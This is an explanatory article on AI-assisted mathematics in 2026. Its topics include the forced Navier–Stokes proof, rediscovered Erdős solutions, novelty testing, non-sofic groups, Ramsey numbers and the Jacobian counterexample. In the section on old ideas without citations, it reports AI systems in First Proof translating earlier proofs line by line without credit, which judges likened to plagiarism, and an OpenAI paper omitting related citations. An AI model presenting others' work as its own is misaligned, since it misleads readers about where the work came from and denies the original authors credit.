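Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", which is good evidence that the proof answers the official question. But most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assume blow-up would happen with or without it, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Two weeks after the announcement, Howlett's article in the same magazine, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, described the route through forcing as a "controversial loophole". Lausson (2026), in *Forcé, non forcé*, called the version without a force the truly fundamental one and noted on 9 September that it was still unsolved.

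The disagreement is partly about what makes a blow-up interesting. Fefferman had told Quanta that mathematicians care about a fluid with no walls because a wall may be responsible for the singularity, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". A sceptic can argue that a force, like a wall, may be responsible. OpenAI replies that its force never becomes infinite, so the breakdown has to come from the fluid's own motion. That is a fair answer to the claim that the force alone causes the breakdown, but the force is still fitted to this one flow with extreme precision, and the ripples depend on it to get started.

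In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, written about the Buckmaster and Alpöge results, Tao described blow-up with a smooth force as widely expected and thought it should be possible even without one. If he is right, the official problem and the specialists' problem have the same answer. OpenAI reported that nearly 100 of its agents, working for about 50 hours, had found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no force. But viscosity makes the Navier–Stokes case harder, and Scientific American described it as unclear whether the forcing method could ever work without the force.

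OpenAI solved the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem as the institute wrote it. It did not prove that fluids left to themselves can blow up according to the Navier–Stokes equations, though a newspaper reader might think it had. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize.

### Ten problems that already had answers

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that problem 339 on Bloom's website looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

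Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had solved them. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, objected that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still useful. Bloom had started the list because he found it hard to keep track of which problems mathematicians had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). An author can solve an Erdős problem without knowing it, so a search for Erdős's name can miss the solution. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Until early 2026, AI helped with the list mostly by finding existing solutions like this one.

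The episode also shows why novelty is harder to establish than correctness. Checking a proof can settle whether it is correct, but a literature search that finds nothing may have missed the right paper. Novelty is even harder to establish when a language model wrote the proof, because the model learned from an enormous number of papers and nobody can list which of them influenced the proof.

Test designers try to get around this by choosing questions whose answers the model cannot have read. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs Adamczewski and Bloom's test, uses problems that were open in August 2026 and compares the date of each solution with the date each model's training data ends. This rules out copying a recent solution, but not a forgotten old one, such as the one in the 1977 paper that settled problem 333.

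First Proof used unpublished questions, a stricter safeguard, but a partial proof for one of them was available online. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist on the team, had overlooked it on his own website, and the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had kept a copy.

### Old ideas without citations

A correct proof of an open problem may take most of its ideas from earlier papers. In the second round of First Proof, the judges found that systems did better on problems resembling published results. In several cases a system had translated an earlier proof line by line, with its terminology and notation, without citing it. According to *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026), a human referee would have flagged this as plagiarism.

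OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is a subtler case. Nine mathematicians examined it and wrote a shorter version of the argument. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument's main ingredients to earlier work in number theory, some of it from the 1960s. The counterexample comes from number systems that extend the ordinary fractions, and mathematicians had already used towers of such systems to build codes and pack spheres. According to the paper, the new step was to let the size of the number system grow without limit. Earlier counts of the same kind of numbers had kept it fixed.

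One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, pointed out that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite some closely related earlier ideas. If a person had written it, she argued, mathematicians would assume that the author had found the ideas independently without knowing the earlier work, because professional norms require people to cite whatever influenced them. A missing citation does not support that inference when the author is ChatGPT, which is in some sense "familiar" with all of the earlier work. Wood wanted mathematicians to agree on how to cite ideas that reach them through AI.

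The model's written reasoning can sometimes help show which earlier work it used. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought the reasoning probably showed the model using work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. He asked whether those three had expected an AI company to build a headline result on their papers.

A result that builds on earlier work may still be original. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes how Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gave the model a question about sets of *k* whole numbers. Adding *h* numbers from such a set, with repeats allowed, gives a certain count of different totals. The question was how large the numbers must be allowed to get for these sets to produce every possible count. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built suitable sets from powers of a number *m*, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, which grow exponentially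 with *k*.

Rajagopal asked, through Gowers, whether much smaller numbers would also work. The powers had worked because adding *m* copies of one power gives the next, which creates coincidences between them. ChatGPT started with a set of numbers that has no such coincidences and added to the set *m* times each number in it. The resulting set has about half as many coincidences as the powers had, which is enough, and its numbers grow only polynomially. Constructions of the starting set go back to 1938. Rajagopal, who knew the surrounding work as well as anyone, called this use of it "completely original", as far as he could tell.

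Gowers noticed that when a model's argument looked clever, a closer look often turned up precedents for it, but he added that much good human mathematics also consists of combining known techniques. The mathematician Nestor Guillen sees this reliance on earlier work as a reason for pride. Guillen (2026), *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, describes language models as a technology that lets people use what others have accumulated, and supports this view by pointing out that Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

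### An attempt to automate the test

Porto, an independent researcher in Argentina, has tried to judge novelty with a program called AViD Journal. It reads a mathematical paper, uses a language model to translate each theorem into Lean, and then applies three tests.

The program first searches for the theorem in Mathlib and in two indexes, one of 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints, and one of about 8 million from journals and textbooks going back to 1826. A language model then compares the closest matches with the theorem and decides whether each is equivalent, more general, a special case or different. Porto had to exclude the paper under test, because the program otherwise reported it as a duplicate of itself. The program also had to ignore papers with later dates, which cannot be the original.

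The program then tries to prove the theorem with six of Lean's automatic commands, most of which get ten seconds each. If one succeeds, the theorem counts as trivial. This test can wrongly label famous results as trivial. For example, one command has a built-in shortcut for the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational, so Porto disabled it for statements about irrational numbers.

The last test compares proofs by the earlier theorems they use. The distance between two proofs is the fraction of those theorems that only one of the proofs uses. If each proof uses four theorems and two of these appear in both, the proofs use six different theorems in total. Four of the six appear in only one proof, so the distance is 4/6, or about 0.67. Proofs that use the same theorems have distance 0. Porto did not use this test on real papers because the program translated only their theorems, not their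 proofs.

Porto tried the program on papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because the results were already known. A better program would face the same obstacles. A Lean translation can compile and still misstate the original result, so a test of novelty depends on an accurate translation. arXiv also deletes the source files of withdrawn papers, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

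The most serious obstacle is incomplete coverage. Rediscovered results tend to be older than the preprint era and missing from the indexes, so the program labels the rediscovery as new. Porto expects coverage to matter less for a burst of results such as the one that followed the Jacobian counterexample in July 2026, when several authors found related counterexamples within days. The possible duplicates in that case were all recent and public.

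## Proofs, examples and counterexamples

By August 2026 AI had settled four famous problems: the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and two of the ten in OpenAI's August release. In all four the AI had produced an object with some wanted property. None was a proof that something always holds, and many commentators thought less of the results for that reason. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains the contrast that lies behind this view. The full argument has four steps:

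- A proof of a general statement has to cover every case, and there are usually infinitely many.
- A counterexample needs only one object.
- Anyone looking for that object may guess as often as they like, because wrong guesses do no harm and one right guess is enough.
- Finding a counterexample therefore takes less insight than finding a proof.

The first step is true, and Lander and Parkin's counterexample to Euler's conjecture fits the other three, since a computer search found it.

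The second step is logically correct but misleading about the work involved. A single object settles the question only once someone has shown that it has the required property. A calculator is enough to show this for Euler's conjecture, but other problems need a proof that covers infinitely many cases, as the first non-sofic group will show.

A counterexample that is easy to check can still be very hard to find. The unit conjecture concerns sums of elements of a group, which multiply much like polynomials. It said that in a large class of groups, only sums with a single term have a multiplicative inverse. Mathematicians in the mid-20th century searched by hand for a longer sum with an inverse and found none. The conjecture came to be "seen as hopeless", Dawid Kielak of the University of Oxford told Quanta Magazine. Giles Gardam found a counterexample in 2021 without using a language model,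 and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it.

The third step leaves out how much guessing goes into proofs. Someone who wants to prove that every object with property P also has property Q often looks for a third property R that follows from P and implies Q, which is a search for one thing that works. Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that a mathematician trying to prove a statement often spends less time on why it is true than on what a proof could look like. For about a century, mathematicians have had a good explanation of why Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, should be true, but the explanation helps very little with proving it. Since Lean can check each attempted proof, an AI system can now guess at proofs too.

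### Two statements with the same form

In a post of 12 August 2026, Gowers tests whether logic can separate the two kinds of result. He uses two well-known results to show that a natural definition fails, namely that a counterexample to "every object of this type has this property" is an object of that type without the property.

Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the theorem reads:

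∃*N* ∀ odd *n* ≥ *N* ∃ primes *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ : *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ = *n*

Gowers leaves out "odd", but the theorem needs it. An even sum of three primes must include a 2, so for even numbers the statement would be a form of Goldbach's conjecture. The opposite statement is that beyond every *N* there is an odd number that is not the sum of three primes. Vinogradov showed that some *N* lacks this property, so by the definition above he found a counterexample. No mathematician would describe it that way, because Vinogradov was not looking for a special *N*; his proof produced one at the end.

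Efim Gluskin's 1981 result concerns ways of measuring length. In ordinary geometry, the points within distance 1 of a centre form a disc. If distance is measured along a street grid, they form a diamond. Any shape that has no dents and is symmetric about its centre defines a way of measuring length in the same manner, and a space with such a measure of length is called a normed space.

To find the distance between two of these shapes, we stretch or shear the first until it fits as tightly as possible around the second. The distance is the factor by which the second must then grow to cover the first. A square and a diamond are at distance 1, because stretching or shearing can turn one into the other. A disc and a square are at distance √2, or about 1.41.

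Fritz John proved that in *n* dimensions every shape is within distance √*n* of the round ball. Going from one shape to the ball and on to another multiplies the two factors, so no two shapes can be more than √*n* × √*n* = *n* apart. The familiar shapes are much closer than that. In 100 dimensions they are about 10 apart, while John's theorem allows 100. Gluskin proved that some pairs really are about as far apart as the theorem allows, up to a constant factor:

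∃*c* > 0 ∀*n* ∃ *X*, *Y* of dimension *n* : distance(*X*, *Y*) ≥ *cn*

He chose the shapes at random. Each is the smallest shape without dents that contains the points one unit along each axis, a handful of random points at distance 1 from the centre, and the opposites of all these points. Two shapes made this way are very likely to be far apart.

Vinogradov's result is clearly a theorem and Gluskin's an example, even though the two formulas have almost the same structure. Each begins with a constant, continues with every *n*, and ends with objects that depend on *n*.

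Gowers explains that the difficulty lies in different parts of the two statements. For Vinogradov, the whole difficulty was to make three primes add up to exactly a given number *n*. Gluskin could easily make his spaces *n*-dimensional, but it was hard to make them far apart. One could even remove *n* from the last part of his formula by writing "*c* times the dimension of *X*".

Logicians have a standard way to turn "for every *x* there is a *y*" into "there is a recipe that gives a suitable *y* for each *x*". Gluskin's result is easiest to think of as such a recipe, which takes a dimension and returns two spaces. The same conversion works on Vinogradov's theorem, but it is unnatural to think of that theorem as a recipe.

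The proofs of some theorems depend on a single well-chosen object or feature. For example, no continuous deformation turns a sphere into the surface of a doughnut. This theorem covers infinitely many possible deformations, but one difference between the surfaces proves it. Every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, but a loop around the doughnut's hole cannot. People still call this a theorem, perhaps because they are interested in the general statement. Gowers considers "what interests us" too vague to explain why AI should be better at one kind of problem than the other.

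Gowers calls an object that refutes a statement a "counterexample" only if people had good reason to believe the statement, as they did with the one Lander and Parkin refuted. Otherwise he calls it an example. The label can change over time, because mathematicians may stop believing a statement after many failed attempts to prove it, and an object that refutes it then surprises them less. Gowers applies this reasoning to two of OpenAI's ten results.

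### The first group that is not sofic

A group's multiplication table lists the result of doing one operation after another, for every pair of operations in the group, such as two turns of a cube. Many groups are infinite, and one of the simplest consists of the shifts along the whole numbers, where a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 5 is a shift by 8.

A pack of a million cards can imitate this group. A shift by 1 moves the bottom card to the top. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 gives the same order as shifting by 8, and any shift from 1 to 999,999 moves every card. A group is sofic if finite packs can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table in this way, with errors on as small a share of the cards as one likes. There is an error on a card if a combination comes out wrong for it, or if an operation other than "do nothing" leaves it in place.

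Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999. Benjamin Weiss named them and asked in 2000 whether any group is not sofic. Nobody found one for more than 25 years, according to the Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest.

A proof that a particular group is not sofic has to cover infinitely many cases, even though the result is a single group. It must show that no set of shuffles of a pack of cards, whatever the size of the pack, imitates the group closely enough.

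OpenAI's proof assumes that a certain group *G* is sofic and derives a contradiction. The shuffles can be drawn as a network, with a dot for each card in the pack and lines from each card to the places where a few chosen shuffles send it. Gábor Kun showed in 2016 that for groups with a kind of rigidity called property (T), this network splits into separate pieces after changes to a negligible share of the lines. Each piece is an expander, a network so well connected that separating any sizeable part of it means cutting many lines.

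In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied a group with property (T) and a second group whose operations commute with those of the first, meaning that the order in which they are applied does not matter. They proved that if the drawing for the first group is a single expander, then every finite part of the second group's multiplication table fits exactly inside some finite group. This was not enough to produce a non-sofic group, because Kun's theorem allows the drawing to have many pieces, and the second group could move cards between them.

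OpenAI's model found that this cannot happen if *G* contains both groups and an operation that carries both of them inside the first. The model compared the sizes of the pieces to prove that the second group then keeps almost every card within its own piece. The proof can therefore pick one piece and apply the 2019 theorem to it. The model also found a *G* that meets this new condition and whose second group is Thompson's group V, which is known to violate the strict condition. So this *G* cannot be sofic.

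Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge saw an early version of this work on 31 July and posted another non-sofic group the next evening. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) keeps the model's general criterion but replaces its choice of *G* with a construction that uses only things he knew before the announcement. He concluded that the criterion was the main novelty, more for its statement than its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it but might never have thought of stating it, because there are countless ways to strengthen the 2019 theorem and many are false or useless. AI models, he wrote, can try things and see what works.

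That supports the idea that guessing helped the model. But by Fournier-Facio's account, the guess that mattered was a general theorem about groups, and he could replace the object itself in a day. This reverses the argument at the start of this section, in which objects come from guessing and theorems from insight. Thom, whose theorem the model had used, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

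OpenAI titled its chapter "A Counterexample to the Soficity Conjecture", but Gowers prefers to call the group the first example of a non-sofic group. Mathematicians had already proposed several ways to construct one, and he doubted that many experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic. OpenAI's own survey of earlier work supports him. It lists constructions that would have given a non-sofic group if certain unproved assumptions held. It also notes that mathematicians had recently disproved the Aldous–Lyons conjecture, which includes the soficity conjecture as a special case. That disproof gave people less reason to believe the soficity conjecture.

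The example also proved useful. In August, Kun and Thom used the model's criterion to build non-sofic groups of a different kind. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (Sandhu and Thom, 2026) gives one among the hyperbolic groups, a much-studied class whose geometry resembles that of negatively curved space. According to Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture*, that construction began as an AI-generated argument that Thom reworked.

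### Colouring the lines between guests

The other result concerns Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern is unavoidable. Mathematicians know fewer than 30 of them exactly, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*.

If every two guests at a party are joined by a line in one of *k* colours, the Ramsey number R(3,...,3), with *k* threes, is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a triangle of three guests joined by lines of the same colour. For two colours, such as one for friends and one for strangers, the number is 6. For three colours it is 17. For four it was known only to be between 51 and 64 when Fan Chung and Ronald Graham wrote UC San Diego's *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles*.

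With three colours, 17 guests are enough to force a single-colour triangle. One guest, Anna, has 16 lines in at most three colours, so at least six of them share a colour, say red. If any two of the six people at the other ends of those lines are joined by a red line, they form a red triangle with Anna. If not, the lines among those six people use at most two colours, and six people are enough to force a single-colour triangle with two colours.

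Each additional colour multiplies the bound from this argument by roughly the number of colours, so the upper bound for *k* colours is about 2.55 × *k*!, where *k*! is 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × *k*.

A lower bound requires a colouring with many guests and no one-colour triangle. The simplest method splits the guests into two groups and colours every line between the groups red. A red triangle is impossible, because two of its corners would be in the same group and the line between them isn't red. The method then repeats inside each group with the next colour, so each colour doubles the number of guests.

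A better arrangement is a pentagon of five guests, with red sides and blue diagonals. It has no one-colour triangle, so two colours are enough for five guests, a factor of √5, or about 2.24, per colour. Before August 2026, the best known factor was about 3.28, and the Ramsey number for 20 colours was known to lie between roughly 21 billion and 6 billion billion.

A quantity grows exponentially if each step multiplies it by the same factor. The upper bound grows superexponentially, because each added colour multiplies it by a larger factor, 10 for the tenth colour and 100 for the hundredth. Nobody knew whether the Ramsey number itself grows exponentially or superexponentially. Erdős offered $100 for settling the question, which is number 183 on Bloom's list.

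OpenAI's model proved that the growth is superexponential. For some fixed number *c* > 0, the Ramsey number is at least

(*c* *k*^(1/3) / log *k*)^*k*

so the average factor per colour increases roughly like the cube root of the number of colours, and eventually exceeds any fixed value. The theorem does not say how large *c* is, so it gives no new information about 20 colours. Steiner (2026), in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*, calls the result a breakthrough and adapts the construction from triangles to closed loops of any odd length.

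The construction divides the guests into blocks, each with its own list of colours that never appear on lines inside it. Every line between two blocks gets a colour that appears inside one of them and is missing from the other. This rules out one-colour triangles with corners in three different blocks, because for any colour, at least two of the three blocks either both contain it or both lack it, so no line between those two can have that colour.

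Another rule prevents single-coloured triangles with two corners in the same block. For each colour used in a block, every guest there gets a number, and guests with the same number are never joined by a line of that colour. The construction ensures that when an outside guest has several lines of one colour into the block, those lines all lead to guests with the same number for that colour. No line of that colour joins those guests, so they cannot complete a triangle.

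The model used a large table of random entries to show that the second rule can be satisfied. The paper states that the table is not new, but its use for this problem is. Like Gluskin's theorem, the new theorem states that there is a constant *c* such that, for every *k*, a suitable colouring exists. It also gives a method for constructing the colouring.

Gowers says that quite a lot of people believed the growth was exponential, and to them the colouring is a counterexample. He had been neutral. Years earlier he had worked on an equivalent question, which asks how few triangle-free networks can together contain every line between *n* guests. He knew that beating exponential growth would require triangle-free networks that could not be split into any fixed number of camps without lines inside a camp, and he had been looking for such networks. So to him, OpenAI found an example of something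 he weakly expected. Whether mathematicians call the colouring an example or a counterexample depends on what they expected rather than on the work involved, so the label is a poor measure of the achievement.

### From August to November 2026

Gowers still thought there was a pattern to explain. Language models could also prove general statements, but he judged that their best theorems were mostly not at the level of their best examples and counterexamples.

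OpenAI's August set included general theorems. One was Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In the plane, the conjecture is that a convex shape (one with no dents) drawn on a square grid has an area of at most 4.5 grid squares if its centre of gravity is the only grid point inside it. The model proved the corresponding bound in every dimension, for every such shape. This is a hard theorem, but fewer mathematicians had been waiting for it than for a non-sofic group.

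The comparison also depended on which problems OpenAI had tried and how much effort it had put into them. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, had solved no Millennium Prize problems "yet", and had not spent much on each problem.

The next famous result, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, fitted the pattern because it established that a certain kind of force exists. Tao described this sort of blow-up as widely expected, so by Gowers's test the result was an example rather than a counterexample.

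In August, OpenAI's model proved that computing the permanent, a sum of certain products of the entries in an *n* by *n* table, takes at least on the order of *n*² log log *n* arithmetic steps. That is barely more than the *n*² steps it takes to read the table. Less than four months later, in November, the proofs that VP ≠ VNP showed that no number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n* is enough. These proofs have to cover every possible way to calculate the permanent with additions and multiplications.

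The Riemann hypothesis is also a statement about every case. A single zero off the critical line would have refuted it, and mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros without finding one, but no amount of checking could have proved it. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, whereas OpenAI's model produced its August arguments by itself, so the two are not exactly comparable. Even so, the most famous problem that AI has helped to solve is now one that needed a proof, and the gap Gowers described in August has closed.

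Gowers may still have been right about the cause. He had suggested that models do well on problems that can be solved by many attempts with known methods, and that finding an example is often such a problem. Proving a general theorem can be one too, so whether the November results are examples or general theorems does not show how much new insight they required.

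## Brute force and search

People who doubt that an AI result took any insight often say that the system found it by brute force, meaning that it tried very many cases with little selection among them. A system can also find an answer quickly through guided search, which uses signs of progress to skip most cases, or through wide knowledge, which lets it recognise that a known method fits. For example, a bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 settings, and a thief using brute force may have to try them all. A thief who can feel each wheel catch needs at most 30 tries, and one who knows that the factory ships every lock set to 000 may need only one.

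### A proof that fills 200 terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is a clear case of brute force from before language models. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

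For 7,824 they produced a colouring, which a computer can check quickly. For 7,825 they had to rule out every colouring, and the number of colourings has 2,356 digits. They used a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once.

Suppose the solver colours 3 and 4 red. Then 5 must be blue. If the solver next colours 12 blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 are also a triple. When a chain like this forces some number to be both red and blue, the solver discards every colouring that begins with those choices. Using symmetries and some number theory, the three researchers cut the work to just under a trillion cases, which took 800 processor cores about two days. The proof came to 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

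Graham paid the $100. The proof doesn't explain why colouring fails at 7,825 in particular, but it establishes a statement about every colouring, so brute force can prove theorems as well as find examples. It also shows that the number of candidates is a poor guide to whether brute force will work. The solver succeeded because each contradiction eliminated an enormous number of colourings at once.

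### Record elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of record rank combines brute force with mathematical knowledge. An elliptic curve has an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians look for its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is also rational, and drawing more lines gives infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rational points this way, apart from a finite set of special ones. This curve has rank 1. To prove that a curve's rank is at least 29, it is enough to produce 29 independent points. Records are stated as "at least" because ruling out a thirtieth is much harder.

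In 2006, Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard University, pioneered the technique behind the recent records. He started from a family of curves that nearly all have rank at least 17 and used a computer to search many of them for extra points. A full search is slow, so the computer first ran a quick test on each curve, counting its solutions in remainders after division by small primes. Curves with many such solutions tend to have high rank, so only those got the full search. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

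Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches based on this technique raised the record to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Scientific American reported on 16 September that Claude had beaten the old record within days, after mathematicians had searched for years (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*). The searches needed a great deal of computing, but Elkies's geometry determined where to search. They have not settled the larger question of whether ranks have any limit.

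### What the Jacobian conjecture states

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. It is the determinant of a square table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. Where it is not zero, the map sends different nearby points to different points. The conjecture allows complex numbers, over which every nonconstant polynomial equals zero somewhere, so a determinant that is never zero must be constant.

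The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, and the conjecture implies that it never does this to distant points either. This doesn't hold for maps in general, since the exponential function keeps nearby points apart everywhere but sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939.

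It is easy to find a map with only one of the two properties. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*) merges points, but its determinant is 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = 0. In Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, explains that the challenge was to find both in one map. The title quotes Alpöge's announcement.

Alpöge's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

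*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

### Checking the counterexample

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except the *z* in *F*₁ vanishes. It sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place. There *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and:

- *F*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
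- *F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- *F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

A computer algebra program can expand the determinant in seconds. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) shows how to compute it by hand, by splitting the map into four simpler steps and multiplying their determinants. Let γ = 2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*, *u* = 1 + *xy*, *w* = γ*u*, *P* = 4*w* − 3*w*² + 2γ and *Q* = *w*² − *w*³ + γ*w*. Multiplying out confirms that *F*₃ = γ*x*, *F*₂ = *P*/(γ*x*) and *F*₁ = *Q*/(γ*x*)².

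| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, γ, *u*) | *x*³ |
| (*x*, γ, *u*) to (*x*, γ, *w*) | γ |
| (*x*, γ, *w*) to (γ*x*, *P*, *Q*) | 2γ² |
| (γ*x*, *P*, *Q*) to (γ*x*, *P*/(γ*x*), *Q*/(γ*x*)²) | 1/(γ*x*)³ |

The product is 2, because every *x* and γ cancels. The last step lists the three outputs in reverse order, and swapping the first and third changes the sign, so the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2. The steps divide by γ*x*, so they fail where that is zero. But the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 everywhere else, it must equal −2 there too.

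The third step depends on precisely chosen coefficients. *P* changes by 2 for each unit of γ and by 4 − 6*w* for each unit of *w*, while *Q* changes by *w* for each unit of γ and by 2*w* − 3*w*² + γ for each unit of *w*. The determinant of these four rates is 2(2*w* − 3*w*² + γ) − *w*(4 − 6*w*), which is 2γ. Multiplying by another γ, from the change of *x* to γ*x*, gives 2γ².

Gao credits the geometric picture behind this to David Speyer. As *w* varies, the point (4*w* − 3*w*², *w*² − *w*³) traces a curve in the plane, and adding γ times (2, *w*) moves the point off the curve along the tangent line there. The third step sweeps the plane with these tangent lines. Just as two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, three tangents to this curve pass through a typical point of the plane, so the map sends three points to one. The determinant of this step is zero only on the curve,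 where γ = 0, and the other steps cancel that zero.

By the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, others had verified the result, according to Fortune (2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the determinant and the three points with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, since a map can leave any additional variables unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

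### Could a blind search have found it?

Two days after the announcement, Tao explained the map in a post on his blog, What's new, titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He judged it "highly unlikely" that anyone could have found such a polynomial by brute force, because the map must satisfy far more conditions than it has coefficients. If its three outputs are polynomials of degree 7 in three variables, they have 120 coefficients each, 360 in all. The determinant can then have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero. A system with so many more equations than unknowns usually has no solution unless there is some special reason for one.

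This argument rules out a search that assumes nothing about the map's form, but it is weaker against one that assumes some structure. Alpöge's map has a symmetry. Dividing *x* by some number, multiplying *y* by that number and multiplying *z* by its square only rescales the three outputs. For maps whose outputs have the same degrees as Alpöge's (7, 6 and 4), requiring this symmetry reduces the problem from 239 coefficients and 679 equations to 20 coefficients and 23 equations, though someone would first have to think of looking for that symmetry.

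Tao found a special reason in the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But a small change in the cubic moves each factor only slightly, so if the linear expression is not also a factor of the quadratic, knowing the pair roughly is enough to recover it exactly from the cubic. Distant pairs can therefore give the same cubic but nearby pairs never do, which is what a counterexample requires.

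The pairs have five coefficients between them, but a counterexample in three dimensions needs three, so Tao imposed two conditions to remove two dimensions. He then had to show that what remained was ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. This works for one type of condition, and Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, rebuilds it by making the simplest choice at each stage:

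- If a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. He therefore looked for a map with an output that does factor, which guarantees that it is a counterexample.
- The simplest suitable polynomial in two variables is *x* + *x*²*y*, which is *x*(1 + *xy*). A 1955 theorem rules it out in two dimensions, so he extended it to *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* and looked in three.
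- For the other two outputs he took *a* + *bz* and *c* + *dz*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are unknown polynomials in *x* and *y*.
- The determinant then contains terms in *z*², terms in *z* and terms without *z*. He made the *z*² terms vanish, which suggested a form for *b* and *d*, and then the *z* terms, which suggested one for *a* and *c*.
- Three unknown numbers were left. Simple conditions on the remaining terms fixed all three, and the determinant came out as −1/9.

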